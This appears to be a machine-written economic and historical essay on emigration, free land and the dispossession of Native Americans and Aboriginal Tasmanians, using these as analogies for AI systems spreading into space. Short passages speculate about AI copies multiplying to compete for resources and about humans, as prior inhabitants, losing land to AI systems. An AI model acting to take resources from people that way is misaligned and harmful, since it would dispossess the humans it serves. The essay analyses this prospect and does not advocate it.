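# Emigration and the Frontier as Relief from Population Pressure, and What They Suggest about AI Expansion into Space

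## What it means for an outlet to relieve population pressure

Population pressure is a fall in income per head that occurs when more people, or other users, share a fixed stock of land and resources. One of the oldest remedies is an outlet, a place where some people can move so that those who stay have more room. Thomas Malthus, the English economist who in 1798 gave the fear of overpopulation its best-known form, discussed emigration as an outlet, and in 1893 the American historian Frederick Jackson Turner made a related claim about free land in the American West. Economists and historians still disagree about what happens to the people who stay behind when a growing population gains access to new territory, and about what happens to the people who already live there.

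The same questions now come up about artificial intelligence, because software copies quickly, every running copy needs energy and hardware, and space holds far more energy and raw material than Earth does. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents running at once on one internal model solved that problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids. AI systems spread as people deploy them, and the systems compete for computing resources as they spread (Lo and Zhao, *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, 2026). Hardware is the limit for now. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million frontier-model agents at once. Energy may become the tighter limit later, once such systems are numerous, a possibility that *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025),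 a survey of expert forecasts, raises for conscious AI systems. Earth intercepts only about one part in 2.2 billion (4.53 × 10^-10) of the Sun's output, according to Nachtrieb and Smith's *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026).

### A model with land and labour

Suppose a region grows a single crop, and its harvest follows the rule

output = A × land^0.4 × labour^0.6

where A stands for technology, meaning everything that lets the same workers get more from the same land. The exponent on labour means that 1% more workers on the same land raise output by only about 0.6%, so each extra worker adds less than the one before. If employers compete for workers and tenants compete for land, the exponents also settle how the harvest divides: 60% goes to workers and 40% to landowners. What each worker receives is the real wage, which is what a wage buys after allowing for prices. (With only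 one good in the model, wages come in units of the crop and there are no prices to allow for.) The landowners' part is land rent, the income that goes to the owner of land for its use. A family that farms its own field receives both, whether or not it ever thinks of them separately.

A hypothetical region starts with 100 workers, 100 units of land and A equal to 1. An outlet then opens, and either ten workers leave or the region acquires a ninth more land and nobody leaves.

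| | At the start | Ten workers leave | Land grows by a ninth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Units of land | 100 | 100 | 111.1 |
| Output | 100 | 93.87 | 104.30 |
| Real wage per worker | 0.600 | 0.626 | 0.626 |
| Total land rent | 40.00 | 37.55 | 41.72 |
| Rent per unit of land | 0.400 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

When a tenth of the workers leave, the wage rises by about 4.3%. Total output and total land rent both fall by about 6.1%, but fewer people share the output. Population pressure is the same mechanism in reverse, so doubling the number of workers on the original land lowers income per head by 24%.

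Extra land has the same effect on wages as departures, because the wage depends only on the ratio of land to labour. It also hurts existing landowners just as much, since their rent per unit of land falls by the same 6.1%. Total rent rises, but the increase goes to whoever holds the new land.

So emigration helps workers and hurts landowners, and the two effects very nearly cancel. The 90 workers who remain gain 2.32 units of the crop in total, while the landowners lose 2.45. If the landowners all live in the region, the stayers (the people who remain in the region that migrants leave) are very slightly worse off as a group. Almost all of the apparent relief is a transfer from landowners to workers, so it matters a good deal which stayers are workers and which are owners.

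Suppose each of the original 100 workers also owns one unit of land. If the ten who leave abandon their fields to the neighbours, each stayer's income rises by 4.3%, but if they keep their titles and collect rent from afar, it rises by only 0.1%. People who say that emigration "makes room" tend to assume that the leavers give up what they held. On this reasoning, AI systems that moved into space but held on to their power supplies and data centres on Earth would free up much less than one would expect from the number that left.

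A land share of 0.4 is sensible for a farming society. In *The Three Horsemen of Riches*, Voigtländer and Voth (2013) model Europe around the time of the Black Death with fixed land and a labour share of 0.6 in farming. Weil and Wilde, in *How Relevant is Malthus for Economic Development Today?*, collect land shares of 0.3 to 0.45 from models of long-run growth, and regional averages of 0.37 to 0.57 from World Bank calculations for agriculture in poorer parts of the world. But agriculture is only one part of most economies now, and emigration raises wages less when land's share of income is smaller. If land takes a tenth of income, the departure of a tenth of the workers raises wages by about 1.1%.

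Weil and Wilde also offer a useful test for population pressure, which is whether a country would be significantly better off per head with fewer people and everything else (institutions, productivity, capital per person) unchanged. With a resource share of 0.4, halving the population raises income per head by 32%; with a share of 0.1, by 7%. These figures use the same kind of rule as the model above, in which labour can replace land only to a limited degree. Making substitution twice as easy changes the 32% to 36%, so the share matters far more than the exact form of the rule. For a poor country with a share of 0.3 and the easier substitution, Weil and Wilde get a gain of 26%, which they regard as significant but small compared with income gaps between countries that exceed a factor of 20. It is hard to guess the corresponding share for a population of AI systems, with sunlight and ores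 in place of farmland.

The model treats all workers as alike, but real migrants differ. IZA World of Labor's *Does emigration increase the wages of non-emigrants in sending countries* gives an example in which the emigration of many doctors raises the pay of the remaining doctors but lowers that of nurses, since fewer doctors need fewer nurses. Capital may also follow the emigrants, the emigrants may send money home, and people from other districts may move in to replace them. A rise in the average wage can also be misleading, because the average goes up when the lowest-paid workers leave, even if nobody's pay has changed.

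A run of good harvests can raise real wages for a few years and so look like relief from population pressure. In *From Malthusian Disequilibrium to the Post-Malthusian Era*, Pfister and Fertig (2020) measured real wages in Germany before 1850 by dividing the day wages of unskilled men in urban construction by the cost of a fixed basket of 11 goods. Bread alone made up more than a third of household spending in the 1760s, and grain prices moved much more than money wages did.

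### How long the relief lasts

Suppose the 90 remaining workers increase by 1% a year and nothing else changes. In about eleven years there are 100 of them again, and the wage is back where it began. A single wave of emigration, however large, raises wages only temporarily. To keep wages at the higher level, one worker in every hundred has to leave each year for as long as the growth continues. If only half that many leave, wages fall by 0.2% a year. The emigrants have children too, so for wages to hold up in the old and new regions together, the total territory has to double whenever the total population does, which at 1% growth is roughly every 70 years.

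Eleven years may be too generous, because a higher wage can itself speed up population growth. In the standard Malthusian account, which Pfister and Fertig set out, a rise in the real wage raises the birth rate and lowers the death rate, and population climbs until the wage has returned to its old level. Refilling is the replacement of emigrants in this way, or through earlier marriages or new arrivals. Its speed depends on how strongly people respond. Voigtländer and Voth use values under which a 1% rise in income raises the birth rate by 1.41% and lowers the death rate by 0.55%. With those values in the land-and-labour model, and a population that was stable at 3% births and 3% deaths a year, refilling alone removes half of the 4.3% gain in about thirty years. Taken strictly, the theory implies that without continuing technical progress, the long-run wage does not depend on the amount of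 land, so new territory eventually supports more people at the old standard of living.

Technology is one way out of this. In the model, growth in A of 0.4% a year is enough to cancel population growth of 1%. Pfister and Fertig derive the general version of that condition and see no theoretical reason why the two rates should balance; where they do, the balance is "fortuitous and potentially unstable". Another possibility is that a temporary gain changes the economy for good. *A Pomeranzian Growth Theory* (Aoki 2021) models the historian Kenneth Pomeranz's hypothesis that relief from land constraints set Europe on a different path from China. In Aoki's model, everyone farms at first and income per head is constant. A large enough addition of land moves the economy into manufacturing, where productivity rises with practice. If something like this happens, counting the years until the land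 fills up again misses the main effect of the outlet.

Human births also replace emigrants less readily than they once did. Weil and Wilde ask whether higher income still raises population growth and answer "clearly no", since population growth now slows as countries get richer. Software may be closer to the older pattern, in which population grew with income. In Lo and Zhao's account, AI systems whose behaviour supports more replication become more common over successive generations, even without any intention to reproduce. If running another copy is profitable, some person or system will probably run it, and making a copy takes far less time than raising a worker to adulthood.

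How long relief lasts can depend more on the rate of growth than on the size of the new territory. At 15% a year, the relief that lasted eleven years in the example would last about nine months. Nachtrieb and Smith, one of whom works for the rocket company Blue Origin, chose that rate because data centres' demand for power, their measure of AI's demand, grew roughly that fast over the last five years of their data. They find that moving from the limits of Earth's surface to the entire output of the Sun would allow only 133 years of such growth, after which a civilisation would need other stars. The number of stars inside a sphere grows with the cube of its radius, so to add 15% more of them each year, the frontier has to move outward by about 5% of its distance from home. Once that distance passes 20 light years, the frontier would have to travel faster than light.

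This is a weak forecast, because nobody has good grounds for extending five years of data-centre growth over centuries. Nachtrieb and Smith themselves list things that might slow that growth, including energy prices and more efficient hardware. But the arithmetic is sounder, and it applies at any steady growth rate. At 1% a year, the frontier would have to move at the speed of light once it was 300 light years out, instead of 20. An outlet can keep pace with growth indefinitely only if growth slows down.

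### Leavers, stayers and prior inhabitants

Unlike the empty territory considered so far, the land that migrants settle usually has prior inhabitants, people who already live there. Their outcomes need a separate account from those of the leavers and the stayers. That account should measure both their income and whether they keep their land, because the two can differ sharply.

Suppose a second territory has the same technology and 100 units of land, all owned by the 20 people who live there. Newcomers are drawn by a wage of 1.14, compared with 0.60 in the crowded region. If 20 arrive, the wage in the new territory falls to 0.87 and total land rent rises from 15.2 to 23.1. The prior inhabitants' total income from wages and rent rises by 6% if they still own the land, but falls by 55% if the newcomers have taken it and the prior inhabitants now work on it for wages.

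Output, wages and the number of people are the same in both cases. The departure of 20 workers also raises the wage in the crowded region by 9% in both, so no one could tell from the stayers' wages alone whether dispossession (the loss of land by its holders through force, fraud or sale under threat) had taken place. The gap between prior inhabitants who kept their land and those who lost it grows as more people arrive. Once the new territory holds 100 people, those who kept their land are 37% better off than at the start, and those who lost it are 68% worse off.

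Owning land matters apart from income because an owner can refuse tenants, a power that wage earners lack. The rule for output doesn't determine who ends up owning the land, which depends on law, force, and what the newcomers want.

Humans on Earth could be either stayers or prior inhabitants. If AI systems go into space, the humans they leave behind are stayers. Workers whose wages AI competition has pushed down would gain from the departures, while people who rent land or sell power to AI companies would lose customers. If AI systems multiply on Earth first, or come back to take more of it, humans are the prior inhabitants and could lose what they hold. Whether they should keep all of it is a separate question. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, take seriously the prospect of mass-produced digital minds with stronger moral claims to resources than any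 human has.

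## Emigration and free land proposed as remedies, 1798 to 1862

### Malthus's case against emigration

Malthus published *An Essay on the Principle of Population* in 1798 and kept enlarging it for almost thirty years. The later editions have a chapter on an obvious objection to his theory, that a crowded country can send people to places that have few. Malthus answers that emigration is only a "slight palliative" and that any relief it brings is brief.

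Part of Malthus's case is that founding a colony was hard. France landed 12,000 men in Guiana in the rainy season, and most of them died; some 2,000 went home. Russia moved 75,000 Christians out of the Crimea to settle abandoned country, where only 7,000 remained a few years later. A new colony starts with more people than its first harvests can feed, so somebody has to supply it from outside. The people who suffer most from population pressure can't afford those supplies, and Malthus concluded that they could never start a colony without the backing of a government or rich leaders.

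Moving to an established colony is easier, but Malthus thought most people would still stay at home because they are attached to their families, can't check what promoters tell them about wages and land, and may have no way back if things go wrong. He pointed out that emigration to America had been unusually easy for many years before the War of Independence, yet poor people in Britain had still been in distress. This is weak evidence, since they might have been worse off if nobody had left.

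Malthus accepted that enough new land would help. If a tract of rich land as large as Britain were suddenly joined to it and let in small farms, the improvement for ordinary people would be "sudden and striking", and the rich would complain about the price of labour. But he thought the improvement would not last. He took the population of Europe without Russia as 100 million and supposed that nothing checked its growth. Within a century, there would be 1,100 million more people than Europe could feed. He doesn't show his working, but the figure follows if the population doubles every 25 years, to 1,600 million, while the food supply grows by enough to feed another 100 million people in each of those periods, to a total of 500 million. In his view, emigration was still seen as a remedy only because nobody had tried it on a large enough scale to see it fail.

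At 1% growth a year, 100 million people would become only 270 million in a century, well below the 500 million that Malthus was willing to assume Europe could feed.

By 1817 Malthus had made an exception for temporary gluts of labour. If some stimulus raises the demand for workers for ten or twelve years and then stops, children born in the good years go on reaching working age after the jobs have gone. He thought Britain was in this position after the Napoleonic Wars, and that "the only real relief in such a case is emigration".

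### Settling paupers in Upper Canada

Robert Wilmot Horton, a junior minister at the Colonial Office, wanted to go much further. English parishes taxed ratepayers to support people without work, and he proposed that they pay for some of these people to emigrate instead. Lamont's 2015 thesis on his career gives the figures from the plan Wilmot Horton published in 1823. Supporting a hundred paupers cost a parish £1,000 a year. The government could settle them in Upper Canada (now southern Ontario) for £3,500, which the parish would repay at £225 a year for 25 years, saving £775 a year from the start. In return, the emigrants would give up all claim to parish support.

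Wilmot Horton called emigration a "safety valve" for the "inconvenient excess of population", seventy years before Turner wrote about the American West. He expected it to regulate itself, because nobody would want to leave once there was enough work at home. In the debates that followed, the term refers to the claim that an open frontier draws people away and so relieves hardship or unrest in the settled region.

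The government paid for two trial parties, both from the south of Ireland, where there was no poor law and the distress was worse. In 1823, 568 people went, and in 1825 another 2,024. The first party cost £22 a head and the second about £20, as Wilmot Horton told the House of Commons in March 1826, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates. (Hansard prints 268 for the first party, but he later described it as 180 families, which fits 568 much better.)

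Most of the settlers seem to have done well. According to Hansard, Wilmot Horton reported in February 1827 that 120 of the 180 families were established on their land, with property worth over £7,000 between them, and that another 40 lived by wage labour. He did not account for the remaining 20. A sceptical member named Bright replied that the organiser of the 1825 voyage admitted to losing 100 of his 2,000 people. Lamont judged the trials reasonably successful for the emigrants, but not proof that the state could settle people this way at an acceptable cost.

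The 2,592 departures were far too few to move wages in Ireland, so they could show nothing about the effect on people who stayed. Wilmot Horton said openly that he had never expected them to. He predicted that if emigration on a larger scale removed the surplus workers, those who remained "would find the wages of labour increased".

He also thought that ratepayers would gain. In Shipley, a parish in Sussex, the poor rate had reached £2,314 a year against total rents of £2,599. Each surplus labourer cost the parish £25 a year, so a hundred cost £2,500. Sending the hundred to Canada would cost about £10,000. If the emigrants later repaid half, the parish could borrow the rest and pay it off at £647 a year for ten years, about a quarter of what it spent on keeping them. Landowners usually lose from emigration, but under the poor law they could gain, since those in Shipley were already paying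 for labour they did not want.

### Filling the vacuum

All these savings would disappear if new paupers replaced the old ones. Critics in the 1820s usually objected that "the vacuum would soon be filled up". Lord Palmerston, a future prime minister, made this objection to Wilmot Horton in a letter that Lamont quotes. He argued that removing 10,000 labourers a year would raise wages, as intended, and that higher wages would spur population growth.

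The economist J. R. McCulloch thought that births would soon replace the people who emigrated. Joseph Hume, an MP who opposed spending public money on emigration, told the Commons in 1826 that McCulloch had said to an earlier committee that removing 100,000 people from Ireland would be a drop in the ocean. Removing 500,000 might have some effect, McCulloch had said, but the population would recover in two or three years unless something held down births. Even the largest official proposal fell short of the lower figure. In 1827 Wilmot Horton's emigration committee suggested that the government help 19,000 families, or 95,000 people at five to a family, over three years at a cost of £1,140,000.

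In England and Scotland, migrants as well as births could replace the people who left. Irish labourers were already crossing the sea for work, and the committee warned that they would fill any gap that British emigrants left, so it gave priority to emigration from Ireland. Hansard records Wilmot Horton telling the Commons in 1828 that the committee believed no public money should go to emigrants until there was a plan to stop others from taking their places.

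The bluntest plan was to pull down the emigrants' cottages so that no new family could move in. Several witnesses told the committee that they had done this or meant to. Malthus, who gave evidence in 1827, said that demolition, together with an end to relief for able-bodied men, "might be something like an effectual remedy". For Ireland, where landlords could merge the emptied smallholdings into larger farms, he allowed that it was "possible that the vacuum might not be filled up". He had softened his position somewhat, accepting that landlords and lawmakers might be able to prevent refilling, but he still expected it to happen if they did nothing.

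Wilmot Horton was lukewarm about demolishing cottages and preferred to restrict or tax new ones in parishes with too many labourers. Robert Southey, the poet and Tory critic of Malthus, called checking population by pulling down cottages "idle, or worse than idle". It is an odd kind of relief, since those who stayed would keep their higher wages partly because some of their children could not find a house to marry into.

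By 1830 Wilmot Horton had a better answer, which was that people in hopeless poverty married early because waiting could not improve their position, while people with some comfort to lose were more careful. He expected one great emigration to raise wages and revive this caution, which would slow population growth. He had given up the idea of continuous emigration as a safety valve. Palmerston, by contrast, expected the same rise in wages to increase births. Nobody at the time had the data to settle the question. Wilmot Horton could not even say what share of labourers had work in any one district of Ireland. Economists have since studied the question in the districts that emigrants left.

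Parliament never paid for a third group of emigrants. The next government introduced a bill that used many of his ideas, but it lapsed in 1831, the year he left for Ceylon.

### Dear land and wage labour

Wilmot Horton's settlers got land almost as soon as they arrived. Edward Gibbon Wakefield, who took over as the leading British advocate of colonisation at about this time, thought easy access to land held colonies back. He developed this theory in books published between 1829 and 1849, as Gillig explains. He argued that if emigrants could get free land, each family would go off to its own small farm, and the colony would lose the advantages of many people working together on large ones. Wakefield wanted the government to take charge of unsettled land (where, in most cases, people already lived) and sell it at what he called a "sufficient price". This price had to be high enough, in words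 Karl Marx quotes in *Capital Volume One* (1867), "to prevent the labourers from becoming independent landowners until others had followed". The government would use the revenue to bring more emigrants to the colony.

Suppose a farm is 80 acres, land is priced at £1 an acre, and a labourer can save £20 a year. He must work for wages for four years before he can buy the farm. If it costs £20 to bring out an emigrant, his £80 then pays for four more labourers. At half the price, he would leave wage work after two years and his payment would pay for only two. So the price determines both how long each settler works for wages and how many people replace him. Wakefield predicted that under this system the supply of labour would be "constant and regular".

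His cautionary tale was about a Mr Peel, who took £50,000 worth of supplies and 300 working-class men, women and children to the Swan River in Western Australia. They left him without even "a servant to make his bed". The land-and-labour model suggests why. In the model, a hired worker in the crowded region earned 0.60, and a family on its own land earned 1.00. If equally good land were free and moving cost nothing, nobody would accept a wage below 1.00. Employers would lose 72 of every 100 workers before wages rose that far.

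Marx devoted the last chapter of his book to Wakefield because he thought Wakefield had made a damaging admission. Economists in Europe described wage labour as a free bargain between equals, but colonial workers who could get land refused it, and Wakefield wanted the state to keep land out of their reach until they had first worked for an employer. Marx called the sufficient price "the ransom which the labourer pays to the capitalist" for permission to stop working for wages. He concluded that capitalism depends on most people having no land or tools of their own.

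The general conclusion goes well beyond the evidence in the chapter, much of which is anecdote from Wakefield, who had a scheme to promote. The narrower claim, that free land weakens employers, is more convincing because Wakefield wanted employers to succeed. But it concerns wages where the free land is. Workers in an older region gain only if enough of them can reach that land, and Marx was pessimistic about this. He thought the United States had stopped being a promised land for emigrant workers after the Civil War, partly because the government had given so much land to speculative companies. He also thought European immigrants were joining the labour market in the eastern states faster than westward migration could remove people from it, much as the emigration committee had feared that new arrivals would replace the workers who left England.

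Britain tried setting high land prices in its colonies for some years. According to Marx, this mainly diverted emigrants to the United States.

### The campaign for free farms in the United States

The American government owned a huge area of western land, much of it home to Native peoples, and by the 1840s it was selling it to farmers at $1.25 an acre. George Henry Evans, an English-born printer who edited a labour newspaper in New York, founded the National Reform Association in 1844 to make this land free for people who would live on it. He expected many wage earners to leave the cities, and wages to rise for those who stayed because fewer people would be competing for work. He also wanted to limit how much land one person could hold and to stop settlers from selling their farms to speculators. Horace Greeley, the editor of the *New-York Tribune*, had been urging unemployed New Yorkers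 to go west since the financial panic of 1837, and his paper brought Evans's cause to a national audience.

Much of this campaign assumed a direct safety valve, meaning relief that comes from poor wage earners themselves moving to the frontier. This works only if a New York tailor, for example, can get to the West and run a farm there. An indirect safety valve is relief that comes from anyone moving to the frontier, because everyone who leaves the settled region or stays away from it reduces its supply of labour. That includes a farmer's son from Ohio who would otherwise have looked for work in a city, and an immigrant who travels straight on to Iowa.

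Some eastern employers opposed free land because they took the reformers' forecast seriously and did not want to lose workers or pay them more. Southern politicians feared that small farmers would outnumber slaveholders and tip the political balance against the South, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. The House passed homestead bills by large margins in 1854, 1856 and 1859, but the Senate failed to act each time, with nearly all southern congressmen opposed, as *Financial History* (2011) recounts. Western boosters, who wanted rapid settlement, came to support free homesteads once the sponsors dropped the ban on selling them, according to *Homesteading, 1862-1882*. Both houses passed a compromise in 1860 that the land reformers did not regard as a homestead act.

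The compromise offered 160 acres to any citizen who headed a family, and to immigrants who had declared that they would become citizens. After five years on the land, the settler would pay 25 cents an acre, or $40 for the farm instead of $200. President James Buchanan rejected it in his *Veto Message* of June 1860. He objected first that Congress had no constitutional power to give land away, but he also made several predictions about who would use the offer.

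Buchanan argued that city mechanics (skilled manual workers) could not take up farms "without entering upon a new occupation", for which he thought their habits had made them unfit. He expected the settlers to come instead from states such as Illinois, Tennessee and Kentucky, where the price of land would fall as people left. He also expected capitalists to send out settlers under secret agreements, taking half of each farm in exchange for improving the other half. He doubted that the poor needed the help, since anyone could already buy 80 acres for $100.

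Buchanan sided with southern interests, and these arguments suited him, but they are more specific than most of what the reformers offered. If he was right about the mechanics, the direct safety valve could hardly work, and eastern employers had less to fear than they supposed. His forecast about Illinois and Kentucky is compatible with an indirect safety valve, and the fall in land prices he predicted there also fits the land-and-labour model.

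Most southern opponents left Congress when their states seceded, and Abraham Lincoln signed the Homestead Act in May 1862. It let citizens, and immigrants who had declared an intention to become citizens, claim up to 160 acres of public land. Claimants had to be at least 21 or head a family, and they must never have taken up arms against the United States. Settlers who lived on and farmed the land for five years received title for a small fee, or they could buy it after six months at the ordinary government price, usually $1.25 an acre. Creditors could not seize the farm for debts the settler had taken on before receiving title. But the Act lacked the protections against speculators that Evans had wanted, because it let settlers sell the land once they owned it and set no limit on how much a buyer could accumulate.

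## How people were removed from land they held, 1780s to 1900

Before the United States could give away farms under the Homestead Act, it had to get the land from the people who lived on it. It bought much of it. English colonists had been buying land from Native peoples since the seventeenth century, and the federal government went on doing so by treaty after independence. The legal historian Stuart Banner gathered the evidence in *How the Indians Lost Their Land* (2005), and there is too much of it to dismiss the purchases as a polite fiction. The United States made some 375 treaties with Native nations, starting in 1778, according to the Hoover Institution. Payments for land had reached about $800 million by the twentieth century, as the Independent Institute reports. Spread over the 1.9 billion acres of the lower 48 states, that is 42 cents an acre, about a third of the $1.25 that settlers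 paid the government. (The true average was somewhat higher, because the government never paid for some of this area.)

In Banner's account, there was no sharp line between sale and conquest, and settlers could increasingly dictate the terms as they grew stronger. He does not conclude that the sales were fair. Dispossession includes sale under threat, so a signed deed does not rule it out.

### Why the land was cheap

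In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the Supreme Court confirmed an old colonial rule that private citizens could not buy land from Native peoples, which left the government as the only buyer. *The Dark Side of Efficiency* (Kades, 2000) argues that this kept prices down by stopping settlers and land companies from bidding against each other. But a tribe with an undisputed claim was also the only seller of its land, so the price depended on what each side expected to happen if the talks failed.

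For a long time, Native nations could inflict heavy losses on those who tried to take their land by force. In 1790 and 1791, the northern tribes crushed two American expeditions north of the Ohio River. George Washington had already told Congress in 1783 that buying land would cost less than fighting for it. Kades thinks American policy as a whole aimed to get land at the least cost, and that settlers would have been more brutal if that had cost less.

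Epidemic disease weakened the Native nations that sold land more than any army did. Estimates of the population of North America before Europeans arrived range from one million to eighteen million, so the death toll is very uncertain. Kades argues that disease killed far more Native people than violence did, which is surely right, but the count he cites of 5,172 violent deaths is much too low. Benjamin Madley's *An American Genocide* (2016) estimates that settlers and soldiers killed at least 9,400 Native people in California alone between 1846 and 1873.

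In 1793 American officials cancelled talks with the tribes of the Wabash valley because smallpox had killed so many of the chiefs. In 1837 the disease killed about nine in ten of the Mandan on the upper Missouri, who had numbered perhaps 2,000. Native survivors of epidemics had more land per head, but they seldom kept it long enough for the recovery that the Malthusian account predicts, in which survivors prosper and their numbers grow back.

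Settlers also destroyed Native people's food supply, at first mostly as a by-product of farming. They cleared the forest, hunted for skins and let loose cattle and hogs that competed with wild animals. William Henry Harrison, the governor of the Indiana Territory, wrote in 1801 that one white hunter killed more game than five Native hunters. Officials noticed that the loss of game lowered the price of land, and they made it part of their plans. General Philip Schuyler advised Congress in 1783 to let settlement drive away the game instead of going to war, and Washington agreed. Timothy Pickering, a future secretary of state, wrote in 1785 that "lands destitute of game will, by hunters, be lightly esteemed".

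Kades compares this to a factory owner who wants a neighbour's farm. The owner would pay up to $200,000, and the farmer would accept no less than $100,000. If smoke from the factory ruins the crops, the farmer may settle for $50,000. The farmer could ordinarily sue over the smoke, but Native peoples had no such remedy for the loss of their game.

Squatters often crossed the boundaries set by treaties. Henry Knox, Washington's secretary of war, saw a cycle in which settlers encroached, Native people killed some of them, and other settlers took revenge. He called this "a principal cause of Indian wars", according to the Papers of the War Department (2011). The government sometimes tried to stop the squatting. Troops cleared squatters from the Ohio valley in 1785, but some returned even though soldiers had destroyed their farms three times. Policing hundreds of miles of frontier took more soldiers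 than Congress would pay for.

But the government could have done more to stop squatting. When General Andrew Jackson proposed seizing the squatters' livestock, which was most of their wealth, the War Department refused. The government enforced the ban on private land purchases much more firmly than the ban on squatting. Kades suggests that it needed a reputation for protecting everyone on the frontier, including people who had started the trouble, because otherwise few would go. Murtazashvili recounts that squatters also formed clubs to defend their claims, which the government usually ended up recognising. It later gave land away partly because a mass of settlers was a cheap way to hold the frontier.

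### When settlers bought and when they fought

*Raid or Trade?*, by the economists Anderson and McChesney (1994), gives a simple model of the choice between buying land and taking it. Settlers buy land when they would lose more by fighting for it than by paying for it, and otherwise take it. Because war destroys lives and property on both sides, both can usually do better by agreeing on a price. The limits on that price depend on what each side expects from a war.

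To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose a tract of land is worth 100 to settlers and 40 to the people who live on it, and whoever wins a war gets the land.

| | Even odds | Settlers much stronger | Settlers much stronger, taxpayers elsewhere pay for the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers' chance of winning | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Cost of war to settlers | 30 | 15 | 0 |
| Settlers' expected gain from war | 20 | 75 | 90 |
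| Most that settlers would pay | 80 | 25 | 10 |
| Cost of war to inhabitants | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Inhabitants' expected gain from war | 10 | −6 | −6 |
| Least that inhabitants would accept | 10 | 0 | 0 |

If each side has an even chance of winning a war, any price between 10 and 80 leaves both better off than fighting. Once the settlers have a 90% chance of winning, they will pay at most 25, and the inhabitants would do better to leave with nothing than to fight. So growing settler numbers make land cheaper but don't by themselves lead to war.

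War becomes likely when a bargain is hard to make or when the people who want the land don't pay for the fighting. Suppose negotiating costs the settlers 12, because they must hold councils and find leaders who can bind everyone. If the settlers bear the costs of war themselves, they would still rather buy the land as long as the price is below 13. If taxpayers elsewhere bear those costs, the settlers gain more from war even if the inhabitants ask nothing for the land. Wars can also start because one side misjudges the odds.

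Anderson and McChesney use this reasoning to explain why relations became more violent over time. Eastern tribes farmed, and their neighbours recognised their claims to land. The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* explains that who could sell what was harder to establish on the Plains, where people followed the bison. A standing army then replaced local militias, so settlers no longer had to do their own fighting, and professional officers' careers benefited from war.

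According to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840, and battles outnumbered treaties in the next three decades. The pattern fits the model, but it can't show which cause mattered most, because the army grew at the same time as settlement moved onto the Plains and the balance of numbers shifted. The count of treaties also ends because Congress ended treaty-making with Native nations by law in 1871, although officials kept negotiating agreements with them.

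A more serious problem is that a treaty counts as trade even if the people who signed it were afraid. Kades objects that American officials never had to choose between purchase alone and force alone, and combined purchase with threats as it suited them. Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo (2020) model this in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism*. The settlers first choose how much violence to use, the inhabitants decide how much to resist, and then the settlers make an offer. If the inhabitants refuse it, war follows. In this model, settlers use violence beforehand to pay less. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, tested the idea on the terms of treaties and concluded that the government's military strength had lowered the prices it paid. Banner's evidence of widespread purchase is therefore compatible with a great deal of coercion.

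### The Cherokee

Thomas Jefferson thought that trade would be enough to obtain Native land. He argued that Native peoples had more land than they needed but lacked manufactured goods, so each side could supply the other. He expected that if they gave up hunting for farming, they would need less land and would sell the rest. In a letter to Harrison in 1803, he added that he would be glad to see influential men among them run into debt at government trading posts, because they would then sell land to pay it off. In 1802, the federal government had promised Georgia that it would buy out Native claims inside the state as soon as it could do so peacefully and on reasonable terms.

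The Cherokee, whose country included much of northern Georgia, increasingly took up the kind of farming that Jefferson recommended. By 1835, when a federal census counted about 16,500 of them in the East, they had ploughs, mills, ferries and a newspaper in their own script. The wealthier families grew cotton with slave labour. But people who had built farms on their land valued it more than before, so farming made the Cherokee less willing to sell, not more willing as Jefferson had expected. After giving up territory in 1819, their council refused to sell any more.

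From 1828 Georgia made it harder for the Cherokees to stay by passing laws that claimed authority over their country and barred them from testifying against white people in court. Prospectors rushed in after gold was found there. In 1830 Congress passed the Indian Removal Act, by 102 votes to 97 in the House. It allowed President Andrew Jackson to offer eastern tribes land west of the Mississippi in exchange for their own. The Supreme Court ruled in 1832 that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee country, but neither Georgia nor Jackson acted on the ruling. Georgia was already giving away Cherokee farms by lottery while the owners still lived on them.

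In December 1835 a small group of Cherokees, without authority from their government, signed the Treaty of New Echota. It sold the nation's remaining eastern land, about 7 million acres, for $5 million and territory in what is now Oklahoma. The cash came to 71 cents an acre, well above the average price. The principal chief, John Ross, sent the Senate a protest with more than 15,000 names, but the Senate ratified the treaty by a single vote.

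Very few Cherokee left voluntarily. In May 1838 General Winfield Scott arrived with about 7,000 soldiers and militiamen, who forced families out of their homes and into camps. Most made the journey west that autumn and winter. The usual estimate is that 4,000 people died, mainly of disease and exposure, but historians dispute it, and the demographer Russell Thornton has argued that the losses may have been twice as high. A simple count of treaties and battles would record the Cherokee's land as purchased.

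### Tasmania

Britain bought no land in Tasmania. When it founded a convict colony there in 1803, its officials treated Australia as land that nobody owned. Most estimates put the island's Aboriginal population at 3,000 to 8,000, though some go as high as 15,000.

For about fifteen years there were few settlers, and violence was sporadic. Then wool became profitable. The number of colonists rose from about 2,000 in 1817 to 12,600 in 1824, and by 1823 they had some 200,000 sheep. The government granted them the open grasslands, which were also the best hunting grounds. Over the next seven years Aboriginal people killed more than 200 colonists, and colonists killed a larger number of Aboriginal people. Nicholas Clements's *The Black War* (2014) puts the Aboriginal deaths above 600. Keith Windschuttle's *The Fabrication of Aboriginal History* (2002) had accepted only about 120 as documented,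 but this is likely far too low, since settlers had good reason not to report killings.

The governor, George Arthur, declared martial law in 1828. Two years later he sent about 2,200 soldiers, convicts and settlers across the island in a line meant to drive the remaining Aboriginal people onto a peninsula. The operation took seven weeks and cost about £30,000. The men captured two people and killed two.

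Persuasion worked better. George Augustus Robinson, a builder whom Arthur employed as a go-between, travelled with Aboriginal companions and convinced most of the survivors, about 200 people, to go to Flinders Island off the north-east coast. Many seem to have believed they would be able to return. Most died there, largely of respiratory disease, and only 47 were left when the government moved them back to the main island in 1847. Today's Aboriginal Tasmanians descend mainly from women who had lived with sealers on the smaller islands or with settlers.

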